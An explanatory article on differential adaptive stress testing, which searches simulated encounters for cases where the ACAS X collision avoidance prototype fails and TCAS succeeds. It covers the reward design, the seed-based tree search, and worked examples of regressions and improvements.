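# Differential stress testing: finding where a new system fails and the old one succeeds

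## Two systems in the same simulated encounter

Differential stress testing compares two versions of a safety-critical system in simulation. Engineers run the new version, called the system under test, and an older one, called the baseline, through the same encounter, which is one simulated episode from its initial state to its end. They search for encounters that the new version fails and the old one handles. They do this mostly when a new system is due to replace one that already works, because a replacement can be safer on average and still fail in situations that its predecessor handled. The main example is *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, in which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues compared a prototype of ACAS X, a new system that helps pilots avoid other aircraft, with TCAS, the system that airliners already carried.

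### What a collision avoidance system does

Aircraft stay apart mostly through planning and air traffic control. Eastbound flights keep to odd altitudes and westbound flights to even ones, and controllers direct aircraft whose paths still conflict. A collision avoidance system is the last layer of protection, an onboard computer that tracks nearby aircraft and instructs the pilot when a collision looks imminent. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), it operates mainly in the final minute before a possible collision. The United States made such equipment compulsory on large aircraft after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986, and the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) came into wide use in the mid-1990s.

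TCAS gives two kinds of warning. A traffic alert points out a nearby aircraft so that the pilot can look for it. A resolution advisory (RA) is an instruction to hold, limit or change vertical speed, typically issued 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The mildest RAs only restrict the pilot, for example "do not descend". Stronger ones call for a climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute, which the system can increase to 2,500 if necessary. It can also reverse an RA, so that a pilot who has begun to climb must descend. When both aircraft carry the equipment, the two units exchange messages to avoid sending both pilots the same way.

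In simulation studies of these systems, a failure is a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Katz and colleagues estimate that the chance of an NMAC also being a collision is below 0.1. The definition of an NMAC does not depend on the shape of the aircraft, so a simulator can treat each one as a point.

No collision avoidance system can prevent every NMAC. Sensors are noisy, pilots take seconds to respond, and crews would soon stop trusting a system that raised an alert at every doubtful approach. So an NMAC in simulation does not by itself indicate a flaw in the system.

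### Hand-written rules and a computed table

TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. In Katz and colleagues' simplified account, the program projects both aircraft's tracks at constant velocity and issues a warning if the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance both fall below set thresholds. To choose an RA, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each with a five-second delay for the pilot's reaction, and selects the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then selects the weakest advisory in that direction that still gives the required separation. The real program has many more rules, such as when to strengthen an RA and when to withhold one because of poor tracking data.

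This design's fixed projections can mislead when people don't behave as the program assumes. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. The design also produces nuisance alerts, which became more common as air traffic grew. Engineers found these alerts hard to remove because changing any one rule can affect both the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are difficult to predict.

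ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed as the successor, replaces the rules with a table of numbers. For each situation the table holds a cost for every possible advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest cost. Five quantities describe a situation:

- the relative altitude of the two aircraft
- the vertical rate of one's own aircraft
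- the vertical rate of the other aircraft
- the previous advisory
- the time left until the aircraft lose horizontal separation

Engineers compute the table by dynamic programming, an optimization method that works backwards in time from the moment of closest approach. They set a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an RA, and they model the probabilities of how the two aircraft may move. The table then gives the expected penalty of each advisory in each situation. In flight, the sensors measure the situation imprecisely, so the system averages the penalties over the situations that the sensor data make likely.

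Katz and colleagues illustrate the result with a small table with only three actions: climb, descend and no advisory. When both aircraft fly level at nearly the same altitude, the best action at first is to wait until it is clearer whether the other aircraft will pass above or below. Once neither climbing nor descending can prevent the collision, the table gives no advisory.

ACAS Xa, the version meant as a direct replacement for TCAS, works differently inside but takes the same inputs and chooses from the same set of vertical advisories. For *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) obtained both systems from the FAA as compiled programs with identical interfaces, so they could swap one for the other in their simulator without changing anything else. If the outcome of an encounter changes after the swap, the avoidance system caused the change.

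### Four outcomes

Run both systems through one encounter and record, for each, whether an NMAC occurs. There are four possible results.

| | Baseline avoids an NMAC | Baseline has an NMAC |
|---|---|---|
| **System under test avoids an NMAC** | both succeed | improvement |
| **System under test has an NMAC** | regression | both fail |

A regression is an encounter that the new system fails and the baseline handles. An improvement is the reverse.

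Now take N encounters. Let R be the number of regressions, I the number of improvements, and B the number of encounters that both systems fail. The system under test fails R + B times and the baseline fails I + B times, so their failure rates are:

F(new) = (R + B) / N

F(old) = (I + B) / N

Subtracting one from the other removes B:

F(old) − F(new) = (I − R) / N

The old system's failure rate minus the new one's equals improvements minus regressions, as a share of all encounters. The two rates therefore determine the difference between improvements and regressions, but not the number of either. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old system fails 400 encounters in a million and the new one fails 300. Improvements then outnumber regressions by 100. There may be no regressions, in which case the new system passes 100 of the encounters the old one failed and fails the other 300. Or the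 new system may pass all 400 and fail 300 that the old one passed. Any number of regressions from 0 to 300 is consistent with these rates. The number can't exceed 300 because every regression is a failure of the new system.

An engineer would respond to these two extremes differently. With no regressions, the upgrade has not reduced safety in these encounters. With 300, the existing design avoids every remaining failure and may contain something worth recovering. The engineer cannot tell which case holds from published averages. Lee and colleagues report NMAC probabilities 17 to 54 percent lower for ACAS X than for TCAS on large sets of encounters, but those percentages are compatible with many regressions or few.

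The number of regressions also depends on what counts as "the same encounter". A simulation contains random disturbances, such as a pilot's decision to turn. If each system received its own random draws, even comparing a system with an exact copy of itself would show regressions by chance alone. Lee and colleagues avoid this by starting both simulators from the same state and giving them the same seed, a number that fixes the simulator's random draws. The disturbances then match for as long as the two systems behave alike. Once one system issues an RA and the other does not, the aircraft follow different paths and the later disturbances can differ too. Over many encounters, the choice of pairing changes R and I but not either system's failure rate.

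### The older system as an oracle

Software engineers make similar comparisons between versions of a program. Regression testing checks that a changed system still does what the previous version did correctly. The literature review *Testing Scientific Software* (2018) reports that developers in scientific computing do this by comparing current output with earlier output. Differential testing runs two programs, or two versions of one program, on the same input and treats a difference in their behavior as a possible bug. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han) describes its use at Google, where tens of thousands of engineers contribute to a codebase of billions of lines and conventional test cases no longer scale.

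Both techniques respond to the same difficulty. A computer can generate millions of test inputs, but someone or something must still judge whether each output is right. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behavior a test oracle, and the challenge of making that distinction the test oracle problem. A complete specification would solve it, but testers seldom have one. They can sometimes build a partial oracle, which gives verdicts on only some inputs, and Barr and colleagues name a previous version of the system as one source for an oracle. Muehlboeck and Henzinger, in their work on monitoring programs as they run, make the strong claim that a second program implicitly supplies the specification of the first. For successive revisions of one program, *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based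 Software Testing* (2025) defines an oracle that need only determine whether a given test should pass on a given revision.

When two ordinary programs disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. *Testing Scientific Software* lists this among the limits of checking a program against an independently written one, and adds that the method assumes the two will not fail in the same way. The first problem doesn't arise with aircraft encounters, because each system can be judged without reference to the other. A system has failed if the two aircraft in its simulator come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, which is the definition of an NMAC.

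The definition does not determine whether a better system would have prevented the NMAC, but comparison with the baseline helps. If TCAS keeps the aircraft safely apart in an encounter where ACAS X has an NMAC, then the NMAC was avoidable. Some course of action open to both systems, possibly issuing no advisory, worked with the same pilot model and aircraft dynamics. The comparison shows this without anyone having to specify the correct advisory in advance.

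When the baseline also fails, the paired run cannot show whether the failure was avoidable. The encounter may have been impossible for any system to handle, or the two systems may share a weakness. Regression tests that record a program's current behavior have a similar limitation. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) notes that they detect later changes in behavior but cannot reveal faults already present in the version used as the oracle.

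A regression shows that a failure was avoidable, but not that the old behavior was better. Disturbances can differ after the two runs diverge, so the older system may have succeeded partly because the simulated pilots maneuvered more gently later in the encounter. A rule that prevents a failure in one encounter may also raise needless alerts in many others.

### Searching for a failure

Regressions between two very safe systems are rare, so finding them takes a deliberate search. Finding an input on which two related programs differ is an undecidable problem, meaning that no algorithm solves it in every case, so *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) proposes a search guided by heuristics. For aircraft, the search for regressions grew out of adaptive stress testing (AST), a method for testing one system at a time. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*,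 by Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, applied AST to an early ACAS X prototype.

AST uses a reinforcement learning algorithm, which improves its choices by trial and reward, to search for disturbances that make the system under test fail. The algorithm selects a disturbance at each step of a simulated encounter, and it earns reward when the encounter ends in failure and when the disturbances are likely ones. Over thousands of attempts, it closes in on the most probable sequence that makes the system fail. This is the sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … that has the largest product p(x₀) · p(x₁) · p(x₂) · … among those ending in failure, where each p is the probability density of that disturbance in the state the simulator has reached. The algorithm needs to run the system but doesn't need its source code.

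The weight on likelihood keeps the results relevant, because in many domains a failure is almost always reachable. The longer 2018 article by Lee and colleagues gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into one's lane at the last moment, and a tester learns little from simulating that. In the same article, they ran AST with two aircraft from 100 starting positions and found an NMAC in 18 of them. In a separate comparison at equal computing time, plain random sampling found no NMACs.

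Some of the NMACs were probably unavoidable. In several, one aircraft suddenly accelerated toward the other just as they were about to pass, which left no time for an advisory to work. In a three-aircraft search, one aircraft had to avoid traffic below while another closed in from above, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether any satisfactory way out existed. AST alone cannot separate such cases from avoidable ones. Differential adaptive stress testing (DAST) runs the new and old systems in two simulators at once and rewards the search when the new system fails and the old one succeeds.

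## How the paired search works

DAST uses the same search algorithm as AST. Lee and colleagues changed only the reward and the simulator, replacing the single simulator with two that are identical except for the avoidance system.

### What the search can vary

In the simulations of ACAS X and TCAS, an encounter lasts at most 50 one-second steps. The starting positions, speeds and headings come from a statistical model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory built from radar records of the national airspace, and they stay fixed throughout a search. The disturbances are three commands that the simulator draws from the same model for each pilot every second: a change of airspeed, a vertical rate and a turn rate.

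Nothing else in the simulation is random. The sensors have no noise, and pilots follow every RA exactly, starting five seconds after an initial RA and three seconds after any later one. While a pilot is following an RA, it determines the vertical rate, and only airspeed and turning remain random. The search therefore cannot produce an encounter like the one over Überlingen, where a crew followed a controller instead of TCAS.

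### Seeds in place of disturbances

Each second, the algorithm picks a seed rather than setting the pilots' commands directly. The simulator restarts its random number generator from that seed, draws the commands and moves the aircraft forward by one second. It then returns the probability density of the commands it drew, whether an NMAC has occurred, and the miss distance. The same seed in the same situation always produces the same commands.

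This indirect control lets the search work without saving and reloading the full state of the simulation, which is how a tree search usually returns to an earlier point in an encounter to try a different continuation. A tester can't save the full state here because the compiled avoidance programs keep information from one second to the next in memory that the tester can neither read nor write. Restoring only the aircraft's positions would leave the programs with memory from a different encounter.

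Lee and colleagues solved this in the original AST paper by replaying the simulation from the start. The algorithm keeps the list of seeds that led to a given point. To return there, it resets the simulator and feeds in the same seeds in the same order, which also restores the program's hidden memory. The same list identifies the situation, so the algorithm doesn't need access to the program's internals.

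Replay works only if the seed determines every random outcome in the simulator. If an outcome also depended on which of two parallel processes finished first, for example, the same list of seeds could lead to different states.

DAST sends each seed to both simulators. The search algorithm needs no changes because the pair, like a single simulator, accepts a seed, moves forward one second and returns numbers. If one simulated encounter ends early because of an NMAC, that simulator stops and contributes no further reward while the other finishes.

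### Growing the tree

The algorithm is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that became well known through computer Go. It builds a tree in which each branch is a seed and each node is the situation that a list of seeds produces. It repeats the following steps a fixed number of times:

1. Reset both simulators and move down the tree from the starting position, choosing one seed per second.
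2. On reaching a situation that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. Finish the encounter with randomly drawn seeds.
4. Add up the reward, and update the average return of every seed chosen on the way down.

To choose among seeds that it has already tried in a situation, the algorithm takes the one with the highest value of

Q + c · √(ln n / m)

Q is the seed's average return so far, n is the number of visits to the situation, and m is the number of times the algorithm has tried this seed there. The second term favors seeds with few trials, so that one unlucky result does not rule a seed out. Lee and colleagues set c to 100. After 100 visits, a seed with 4 trials gets a bonus of about 107 and a seed with 25 trials gets about 43. Between these two, the algorithm picks the less explored seed unless its average return is more than 64 points lower.

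The supply of seeds to use as moves is practically unlimited, and this formula always gives priority to an untried one. Without some restriction, the algorithm would try a new seed on every visit and never learn what follows any of them. Progressive widening lets the algorithm add a new seed to a situation only while the number of seeds there is below k · n^α. Otherwise, it must reuse an old one. With the published settings, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a situation has about 25 seeds after 100 visits and about 450 after 3,000, so even at the starting position, the algorithm tries each seed six or seven times on average.

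The random seeds in step 3 are drawn uniformly, which gives the simulated pilots' commands the same probabilities as in the airspace model, so the search starts from normal flying and gradually favors sequences that lead to trouble. The best encounter will probably turn up during one of these random completions, which the tree does not record, so the algorithm separately stores the best list of seeds it has seen. For DAST, Lee and colleagues kept the ten best lists from each search and checked which of them contained an NMAC. A search of 3,000 repetitions from one starting position took three hours on a single processor, twice as long as AST, because every repetition runs two simulators.

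### The reward, term by term

The reward has five terms. Let d₁ be the miss distance in the simulator with the system under test and d₂ the miss distance in the simulator with the baseline. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probability densities of the disturbances in the two simulators. The algorithm receives:

- +R_E if the system under test fails
- −d₁ if the system under test finishes without failing
- −R_E if the baseline fails
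- +d₂ if the baseline finishes without failing
- log p₁ + log p₂ for each second of the encounter

The event reward, R_E, is a nonnegative constant that the tester chooses. The reward uses logarithms because reinforcement learning maximizes a sum, while the likelihood of a sequence is a product, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the densities. L denotes the total of all these logarithms over the encounter, in both simulators. Each system then contributes exactly one of its two final terms, which gives four possible returns.

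| Outcome | Final terms | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Regression (only the system under test fails) | +R_E and +d₂ | R_E + d₂ + L |
| Both fail | +R_E and −R_E | L |
| Neither fails | −d₁ and +d₂ | d₂ − d₁ + L |
| Improvement (only the baseline fails) | −d₁ and −R_E | −R_E − d₁ + L |

The miss distances guide the search before it has found any failure. In their original AST paper, Lee and colleagues first wrote a reward that gave 0 for a failure and minus infinity for every other ending. Under that reward, a near collision scores the same as an encounter in which the aircraft pass miles apart, so the search is little better than random sampling. They replaced the minus infinity with a penalty that shrinks as the aircraft get closer. In DAST, the difference d₂ − d₁ guides the paired search in the same way. It grows as the aircraft pass closer together under the new system and farther apart under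 the old one. In that respect it resembles regret, which in work on learned policies is the gap between a reference policy and a tested one.

Straight-line distance is an imperfect measure of how close an encounter came to an NMAC, because an NMAC has different horizontal and vertical limits. Two aircraft 450 feet apart at the same altitude have an NMAC, but an aircraft passing 150 feet directly above another does not. This affects how the search moves toward failures, but not which encounters count as failures, because the simulator tests for an NMAC separately.

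### An example in feet

The reward adds distances in feet to logarithms, and an example with invented figures shows the effect. Suppose a search from one starting position has found four encounters, and the tester has set R_E to 1,000.

| Encounter | Outcome | d₁ (feet) | d₂ (feet) | L | Return if R_E = 1,000 | Return if R_E = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | only the new system fails | – | 600 | −60 | 1,540 | 540 |
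| B | both fail | – | – | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| C | neither fails | 200 | 900 | −30 | 670 | 670 |
| D | only the new system fails | – | 2,000 | −90 | 2,910 | 1,910 |

A scores 1,000 + 600 − 60 = 1,540, and C scores 900 − 200 − 30 = 670, so the regression outranks the near miss, as intended. But D scores 1,000 + 2,000 − 90 = 2,910 and outranks A, even though D is much less likely, because the old system kept the aircraft 1,400 feet further apart in D than in A. D's L is lower by 30, so the product of its densities is smaller by a factor of e³⁰, or about ten trillion. If the two simulators drew the same disturbances throughout, L counts each of them twice, and D's sequence is about three million times less likely than A's.

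So the reward does not strictly pick out the most likely regression, which Lee and colleagues describe as the goal. The AST reward comes closer, because every failure earns the same R_E and only likelihood separates one failure from another. In DAST, two regressions can also differ in d₂, and one foot of d₂ counts as much as one unit of log-likelihood.

Miss distance also appears to outweigh likelihood in the reported results. One NMAC in the original AST paper had a probability density of 5.3 · 10⁻¹⁸, whose natural logarithm is about −40, so the likelihood of that entire encounter counts about as much as 40 feet of miss distance. Lee and colleagues plotted the average return of the best encounters that AST found, and the values fell roughly between −2,200 and −1,400. Most of that must come from miss distance.

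Counting d₂ has some merit, because a regression in which the old system kept the aircraft 2,000 feet apart is less likely to depend on small details than one in which they barely avoided an NMAC. A tester who cares more about likelihood could cap d₂. With a cap of 600 feet, D's return falls to 1,510 and A has the highest return.

The choice of units can also affect how encounters rank. Pilot commands are continuous, so Lee and colleagues use densities instead of probabilities, and a density depends on the units. Measuring turn rates in degrees instead of radians lowers the log density of each draw by about 4. This doesn't change the ranking of two encounters of equal length, but an encounter that ends early in an NMAC has fewer draws, so its return would rise relative to that of a longer one.

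### The missing value of R_E

How well this reward works depends on R_E, which is missing from the parameter tables in Lee and colleagues' papers. The tables list the number of steps and repetitions, the exploration constant c, and the widening constants k and α.

The value might have been zero. The first AST reward gave 0 for a failure, and the event reward in a later AST package by the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL) defaults to 0. NASA's *fmdtools-AdaStress integration*, an example that applies AST to a simulated pump, sets it to 200 instead.

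Zero works for AST because a failure then scores 0 + L and an encounter without one scores −d + L. The second score is at least 100 lower, since aircraft outside an NMAC are at least 100 feet apart. In DAST, zero lowers regression A's score to 540, and encounter C moves ahead of it with 670, although neither system fails in C. If enough encounters like C fill the list of the ten best, the search discards a regression it had found.

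A tester can rule this out by setting R_E above the starting distance between the aircraft plus an allowance for differences in L, because neither miss distance can be larger than that starting distance. Raising R_E doesn't change the order of A and D, because both receive it.

### When the two systems act differently

The two simulations should stay matched for a few seconds beyond the first advisory that only one system issues, because the pilot needs five seconds to respond. After that, the same seed can produce different disturbances in the two simulations.

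This happens because the probabilities of a pilot's next command depend on the current situation. Suppose that, in an invented model, a pilot in level flight begins a turn if a random number is above 0.95, and a climbing pilot begins one if it is above 0.8. If the seed yields 0.9 and an advisory from one system has put the aircraft into a climb, the pilot in that simulator turns, while the pilot in the other, still in level flight, does not. The algorithm sets a new seed each second, so an extra draw in one simulator cannot misalign all the later draws, but the same draw can still produce different commands in different situations.

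From then on, the two simulations are different encounters that started the same way, so the new system may fail only because its simulated pilots happened to fly less helpfully.

In a random sample of encounters, this kind of luck favors each system about equally often. A search instead tries thousands of lists of seeds and keeps those with the highest return. Suppose two equally good systems differ only in that one issues each advisory a second later. Their simulations will separate, and the search will look for seeds that bring the tested system bad luck and the baseline good luck. If it finds some, it reports a regression, although neither system is worse. In such a case, running the search in both directions, as Lee and colleagues did with ACAS X and TCAS, would produce regressions for both systems.

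The likelihood term limits this effect because unusual pilot behavior lowers L, but only by a few points, while the baseline may gain hundreds of feet. The limit also depends on when the term stops. In the paper that introduced DAST, the algorithm receives log p₁ + log p₂ only as long as neither simulator has had an NMAC. If the new system fails at 40 seconds, the rest of the baseline's encounter doesn't affect the likelihood term, so an improbable escape is penalized no more than an ordinary one. The longer article, *Adaptive Stress Testing*, fixes this by continuing the term until both simulations have ended.

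A tester who has found a regression can check how much of it was luck by replaying the seeds up to the point where the systems first act differently, then continuing from there many times in both simulators with new seeds. If the new system fails in 700 of 1,000 continuations and the old one in 5, the new system's choice at that point probably caused the failure. If they fail in 12 and 9, the regression was mostly luck. A thousand continuations take about a third as much computation as a search of 3,000 repetitions.

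### Holding the disturbances fixed

The other option is to record the disturbances and impose the same ones on both systems. Every turn and change of speed would then be the same in the two simulations, and only the advisories and their consequences would differ. This gives a cleaner comparison of the two systems' decisions, but it requires a simulator that accepts disturbances from outside. AdaStress, a later NASA software package for AST, only sets a seed in black-box mode, but in gray-box mode it can draw the random variables itself and pass their values to the simulator.

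Imposing the same disturbances on both systems makes the test less realistic, because people respond to what is around them. Suppose a simulated car stops for a pedestrian, who then crosses in front of it. If a second driving system doesn't stop and the tester imposes the same disturbances, the pedestrian steps out at the same moment in front of a moving car. This looks like a failure of the second system, but few pedestrians would have crossed. The pedestrian's movement should have a low probability density in the new situation, provided the simulator models pedestrians well enough.

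Fixing the disturbances loses less for aircraft. While a pilot is following an RA, the RA already determines the vertical rate in Lee and colleagues' simulator, so fixing the disturbances would affect only airspeed and turns. Those can still depend on the situation, since a pilot who has leveled off may turn at a different moment from one who is still descending. Some disturbances, such as wind that blows the same way wherever the aircraft are, do not depend on the situation. A shared seed can produce identical values for these in both simulators, and a tester loses nothing by fixing them.

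### Two simpler methods

DAST is not the only way to look for regressions. Lee and colleagues compare it with two simpler methods that use the same simulators.

A tester can draw random encounters, run both systems through each one and keep those that only the new system fails. This is inefficient because nothing steers the draws toward failures. If one encounter in 100,000 is a regression, the tester needs about 300,000 encounters for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. But because the encounters appear with their natural frequency, the tester can also estimate how often each of the four outcomes occurs. DAST cannot provide those estimates because it searches for extreme cases. The number it finds depends on the settings and the computing time.

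The alternative that Lee and colleagues consider perhaps slightly better is to run AST on the new system alone, replay each failure on the old system, and keep those where the old system succeeds. This search is directed, but it doesn't use the baseline until the end. If only encounters A and B were possible from the starting position in the example, AST would look for the new system's most likely failure, which is B. The replay would show that the old system fails too, so the tester would discard B and never find A. DAST gives A a return of 1,540 and B a return of −20.

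Search followed by replay can miss many regressions in this way, because the encounters that are hardest for one system tend to be hard for the other. A tester could miss fewer by keeping the ten best failures from each search, as Lee and colleagues did for DAST, though all ten may be variations on B.

This method also has advantages. It runs only one simulator during the search, so with the same compute it can cover about twice as many starting positions. It ranks the regressions it finds by likelihood, without any influence from d₂. It also reduces the problem of luck, because the search doesn't select seeds that happen to help the old system, though it still selects seeds that hurt the new one. If the two simulations diverge when the tester replays those seeds on the old system, the old system may not have the same bad luck and can look better than it is. A regression found this way therefore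 needs the same check with fresh continuations.

### What the reward leaves out

The largest omission is the encounters that both systems fail. R_E cancels out there, and the return is just L, which is usually negative. An encounter without a failure scores higher if the old system's margin exceeds the new one's by enough to make up for any difference in likelihood. The algorithm therefore moves away from encounters that both systems fail, including those caused by a shared weakness that a better design could remove. If a new system fails 300 encounters in a million and the old system also fails 290 of them, DAST searches for the other 10. A tester who wants to understand most of the new system's remaining risk has to run AST as well.

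The reward is also the same for every NMAC, so a pass 490 feet apart at the same altitude counts as much as a direct hit. It does not include unnecessary alerts or reversed advisories, so a new system could double the number of nuisance alerts without producing a regression.

Testers can also deliberately narrow the search further by changing the reward. In the DAST experiment, Lee and colleagues added a strong penalty for encounters in which a pilot accelerates hard against an advisory, because the ACAS X team already knew that such encounters could end in an NMAC and wanted to see others. The penalty kept the results varied, but it also made the search unlikely to find cases where TCAS handles such pilots better than ACAS X does.

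The algorithm doesn't control the starting position either, which is drawn at random. The search explores what the pilots might do from there. A regression that needs a rare arrangement of aircraft will appear only if that arrangement is among the draws. When a search ends without an NMAC, either none was possible from that starting position or 3,000 repetitions were too few to find one, and the result does not show which.

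## ACAS X against TCAS, searched in both directions

Lee and colleagues first used DAST to look for encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS succeeds. Their longer article repeats that experiment and adds a second, with TCAS under test and ACAS X as the baseline, to look for encounters where ACAS X improves on TCAS.

The new system was a prototype, ACAS Xa version 0.10.3, and the old one was TCAS II version 7.1. In one simulator both aircraft carried ACAS X, and in the other both carried TCAS. No encounter paired an aircraft carrying ACAS X with one carrying TCAS, although such encounters will happen while airlines are changing over.

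Each experiment searched from 2,700 starting positions, with 3,000 repetitions for each. Lee and colleagues combine the two parts of the Lincoln Laboratory airspace model to get realistic starting positions that are likely to lead to an NMAC. One part models how two aircraft are placed relative to each other at their closest approach, and the other models how the pilots' commands change from second to second. At three hours per position, one experiment takes 8,100 processor-hours, or about eleven months on a single processor.

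The simulator had the perfect sensors and obedient pilots described earlier. In the longer article, Lee and colleagues don't mention the penalty for accelerating hard against an advisory, so it is unclear whether the penalty applied to the reversed search. If it didn't, the reversed search could have included a kind of TCAS failure that the search for ACAS X failures avoided.

### Ten starting positions against 22

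With the ten best encounters kept from each starting position, each experiment produced 27,000.

| | ACAS X under test | TCAS under test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting positions searched | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Encounters kept | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Encounters with an NMAC | 28 | 39 |
| Starting positions that led to them | 10 | 22 |

Lee and colleagues report that DAST found 28 NMACs with ACAS X and 39 with TCAS, or 39.3 percent more with TCAS. They call it reassuring that studies based on random sampling also favor ACAS X.

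The last row gives the fairer comparison, because encounters that share the aircraft's initial positions, speeds and headings are not independent. If two aircraft start on courses that bring them together at high vertical speed, many of the 3,000 repetitions will end close to an NMAC, and several of the ten best may be versions of the same event. The algorithm also makes the encounters more similar by returning to early seeds that did well. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* similarly reports that AST often finds one type of failure repeatedly.

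One starting position that leads to ten NMACs adds as much to the encounter count as ten positions that lead to one each, though its ten NMACs may all come from the same weakness. Starting positions that led to any NMACs led to 2.8 on average when ACAS X was under test and 1.8 when TCAS was, so counting encounters makes the two systems look more alike. Counting by starting position, the search succeeded 2.2 times as often against TCAS as against ACAS X.

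That ratio is based on 32 successes, split 10 to 22. If the two searches were equally likely to succeed, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in twenty. The data are consistent with anything from nearly equal numbers of successes to about five times as many against TCAS.

Ten out of 2,700, or 0.37 percent, is the share of starting positions from which this search, with this budget, found an NMAC and ranked it among its ten best results. Neither pair of numbers is a failure rate, because a position where the search finds a regression adds one to the count whether random pilot behavior would cause a regression there once in a hundred flights or once in a million. More repetitions would probably have raised both totals.

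For these totals, Lee and colleagues counted encounters that contained an NMAC, but they don't state whether the baseline avoided it in each one. The baseline did avoid it in all seven encounters they describe in detail.

It would also help to know whether the two experiments used the same 2,700 starting positions. If they did, a position that gave failures in both directions would suggest that the outcome depended on chance differences between the simulated pilots after the two simulations diverged.

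### Encounters that only ACAS X failed

Three of the seven encounters are regressions. In the one that Lee and colleagues describe first, both aircraft fly at more than 70 feet per second vertically, or 4,200 feet per minute, toward each other's altitude. The plots published by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues show the order of the advisories, and the encounter runs as follows:

1. At the start, one aircraft is descending from above and the other is climbing from below. The climbing aircraft is also turning away.
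2. At 8 seconds, the climbing aircraft starts to turn toward the other one.
3. Shortly afterwards, ACAS X issues "do not descend" to the upper aircraft and "do not climb" to the lower one, so both pilots have to level off.
4. For five seconds, neither pilot responds. At these speeds, the vertical gap shrinks by 700 feet.
5. The pilots begin to level off but can't do so in time, and the aircraft cross in altitude.
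6. ACAS X then strengthens both advisories in their original direction. The aircraft that started above is now below and receives an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The other receives an instruction to descend.
7. Both pilots comply, which brings the aircraft back together, and an NMAC occurs at 40 seconds.

For a standard climb or descent, the pilot should accelerate at a quarter of g, about 8 feet per second squared. At that rate, an aircraft moving vertically at 70 feet per second needs almost nine seconds and about 300 feet to level off. The five-second delay adds 350 feet. The two aircraft together need about 1,300 feet, so an advisory that comes when they are vertically closer than that can't prevent the crossing.

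TCAS issued no RA in this encounter, and there was no NMAC. Two aircraft closing vertically at 140 feet per second are within 100 feet vertically for only about a second and a half. They have an NMAC only if they are also within 500 feet horizontally during that time. Leveling off keeps them at similar altitudes for longer, and in this case the strengthened advisories then reduced the vertical gap again.

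In another regression, one aircraft flies roughly straight and level while the other turns and climbs at more than 80 feet per second. Both systems direct the level aircraft to climb and the other to descend, but TCAS acts earlier and issues the descent immediately. ACAS X first issues only "do not climb" and then a descent. The climbing aircraft can't stop its climb in time, and the ACAS X simulation ends in an NMAC at 45 seconds. Many of the NMACs in the ACAS X search involved an aircraft that was turning while it climbed or descended very fast.

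The remaining example involves almost no vertical movement before the advisories. The two aircraft start out heading apart but turning toward each other, and both turns tighten at 25 seconds. ACAS X issues its advisories nine seconds before the NMAC, and they require the aircraft to cross in altitude. The pilots take five of those seconds to respond, and in the other four, an acceleration of a quarter of g moves each aircraft about 64 feet. TCAS issues its RAs earlier and in the opposite directions, so the aircraft that climbs under ACAS X descends under TCAS, and there is no NMAC.

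### Encounters that only TCAS failed

The clearest of the four improvements Lee and colleagues describe is an encounter in which the aircraft approach almost head-on at nearly the same altitude and cross in altitude three times.

1. At 17 seconds, one of the aircraft, call it B, changes its vertical rate.
2. TCAS issues its first RAs just as the aircraft cross in altitude for the first time. Aircraft A has to descend and B has to climb.
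3. During the five-second delay, A moves above B. When the pilots respond, A descends toward B and B climbs toward A.
4. TCAS reverses both advisories, so A has to climb and B has to descend.
5. The pilots need three seconds to react and keep following the earlier RAs in the meantime. The aircraft cross for the second time, which leaves A below B.
6. The pilots now follow the reversed RAs. A climbs, B descends, and they cross for the third time, with an NMAC at 40 seconds.

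Each instruction would have suited the aircraft's positions a few seconds earlier. ACAS X issues its RAs slightly sooner, instructs A to climb and B to descend, and does not change these instructions, so the aircraft cross once and separate.

Lee and colleagues suggest that tracking may explain much of the difference. Both systems estimate the other aircraft's vertical rate from altitude reports, which come in steps of 25 feet. The simulator included this rounding but no sensor noise. An aircraft climbing at 10 feet per second changes its reported altitude only every two and a half seconds, so an estimate made right after the vertical rate changes is often out of date. TCAS smooths the reports with a simple fixed-weight filter, while ACAS X uses a modified Kalman filter, which weighs each new measurement by how uncertain the current estimate is. In earlier work, the ACAS X filter gave smaller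 errors and less lag.

The same pattern appears when both aircraft are descending at different rates on perpendicular courses. They have already crossed in altitude and are separating when TCAS issues an RA that makes them cross again. TCAS then reverses the RA, they cross a third time, and an NMAC occurs at 43 seconds. In this case, the RAs come just after a change in turn rate rather than vertical rate. ACAS X tells one aircraft early on not to descend, then to climb, and issues no advisory to the other.

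In another encounter at right angles, TCAS instructs the aircraft to cross in altitude, then reverses the instruction shortly before they do. They cross anyway, and the pilots then turn back toward each other. Lee and colleagues think the first RA would probably have worked if TCAS had kept it. Because TCAS issued that RA late, the choice of direction was close.

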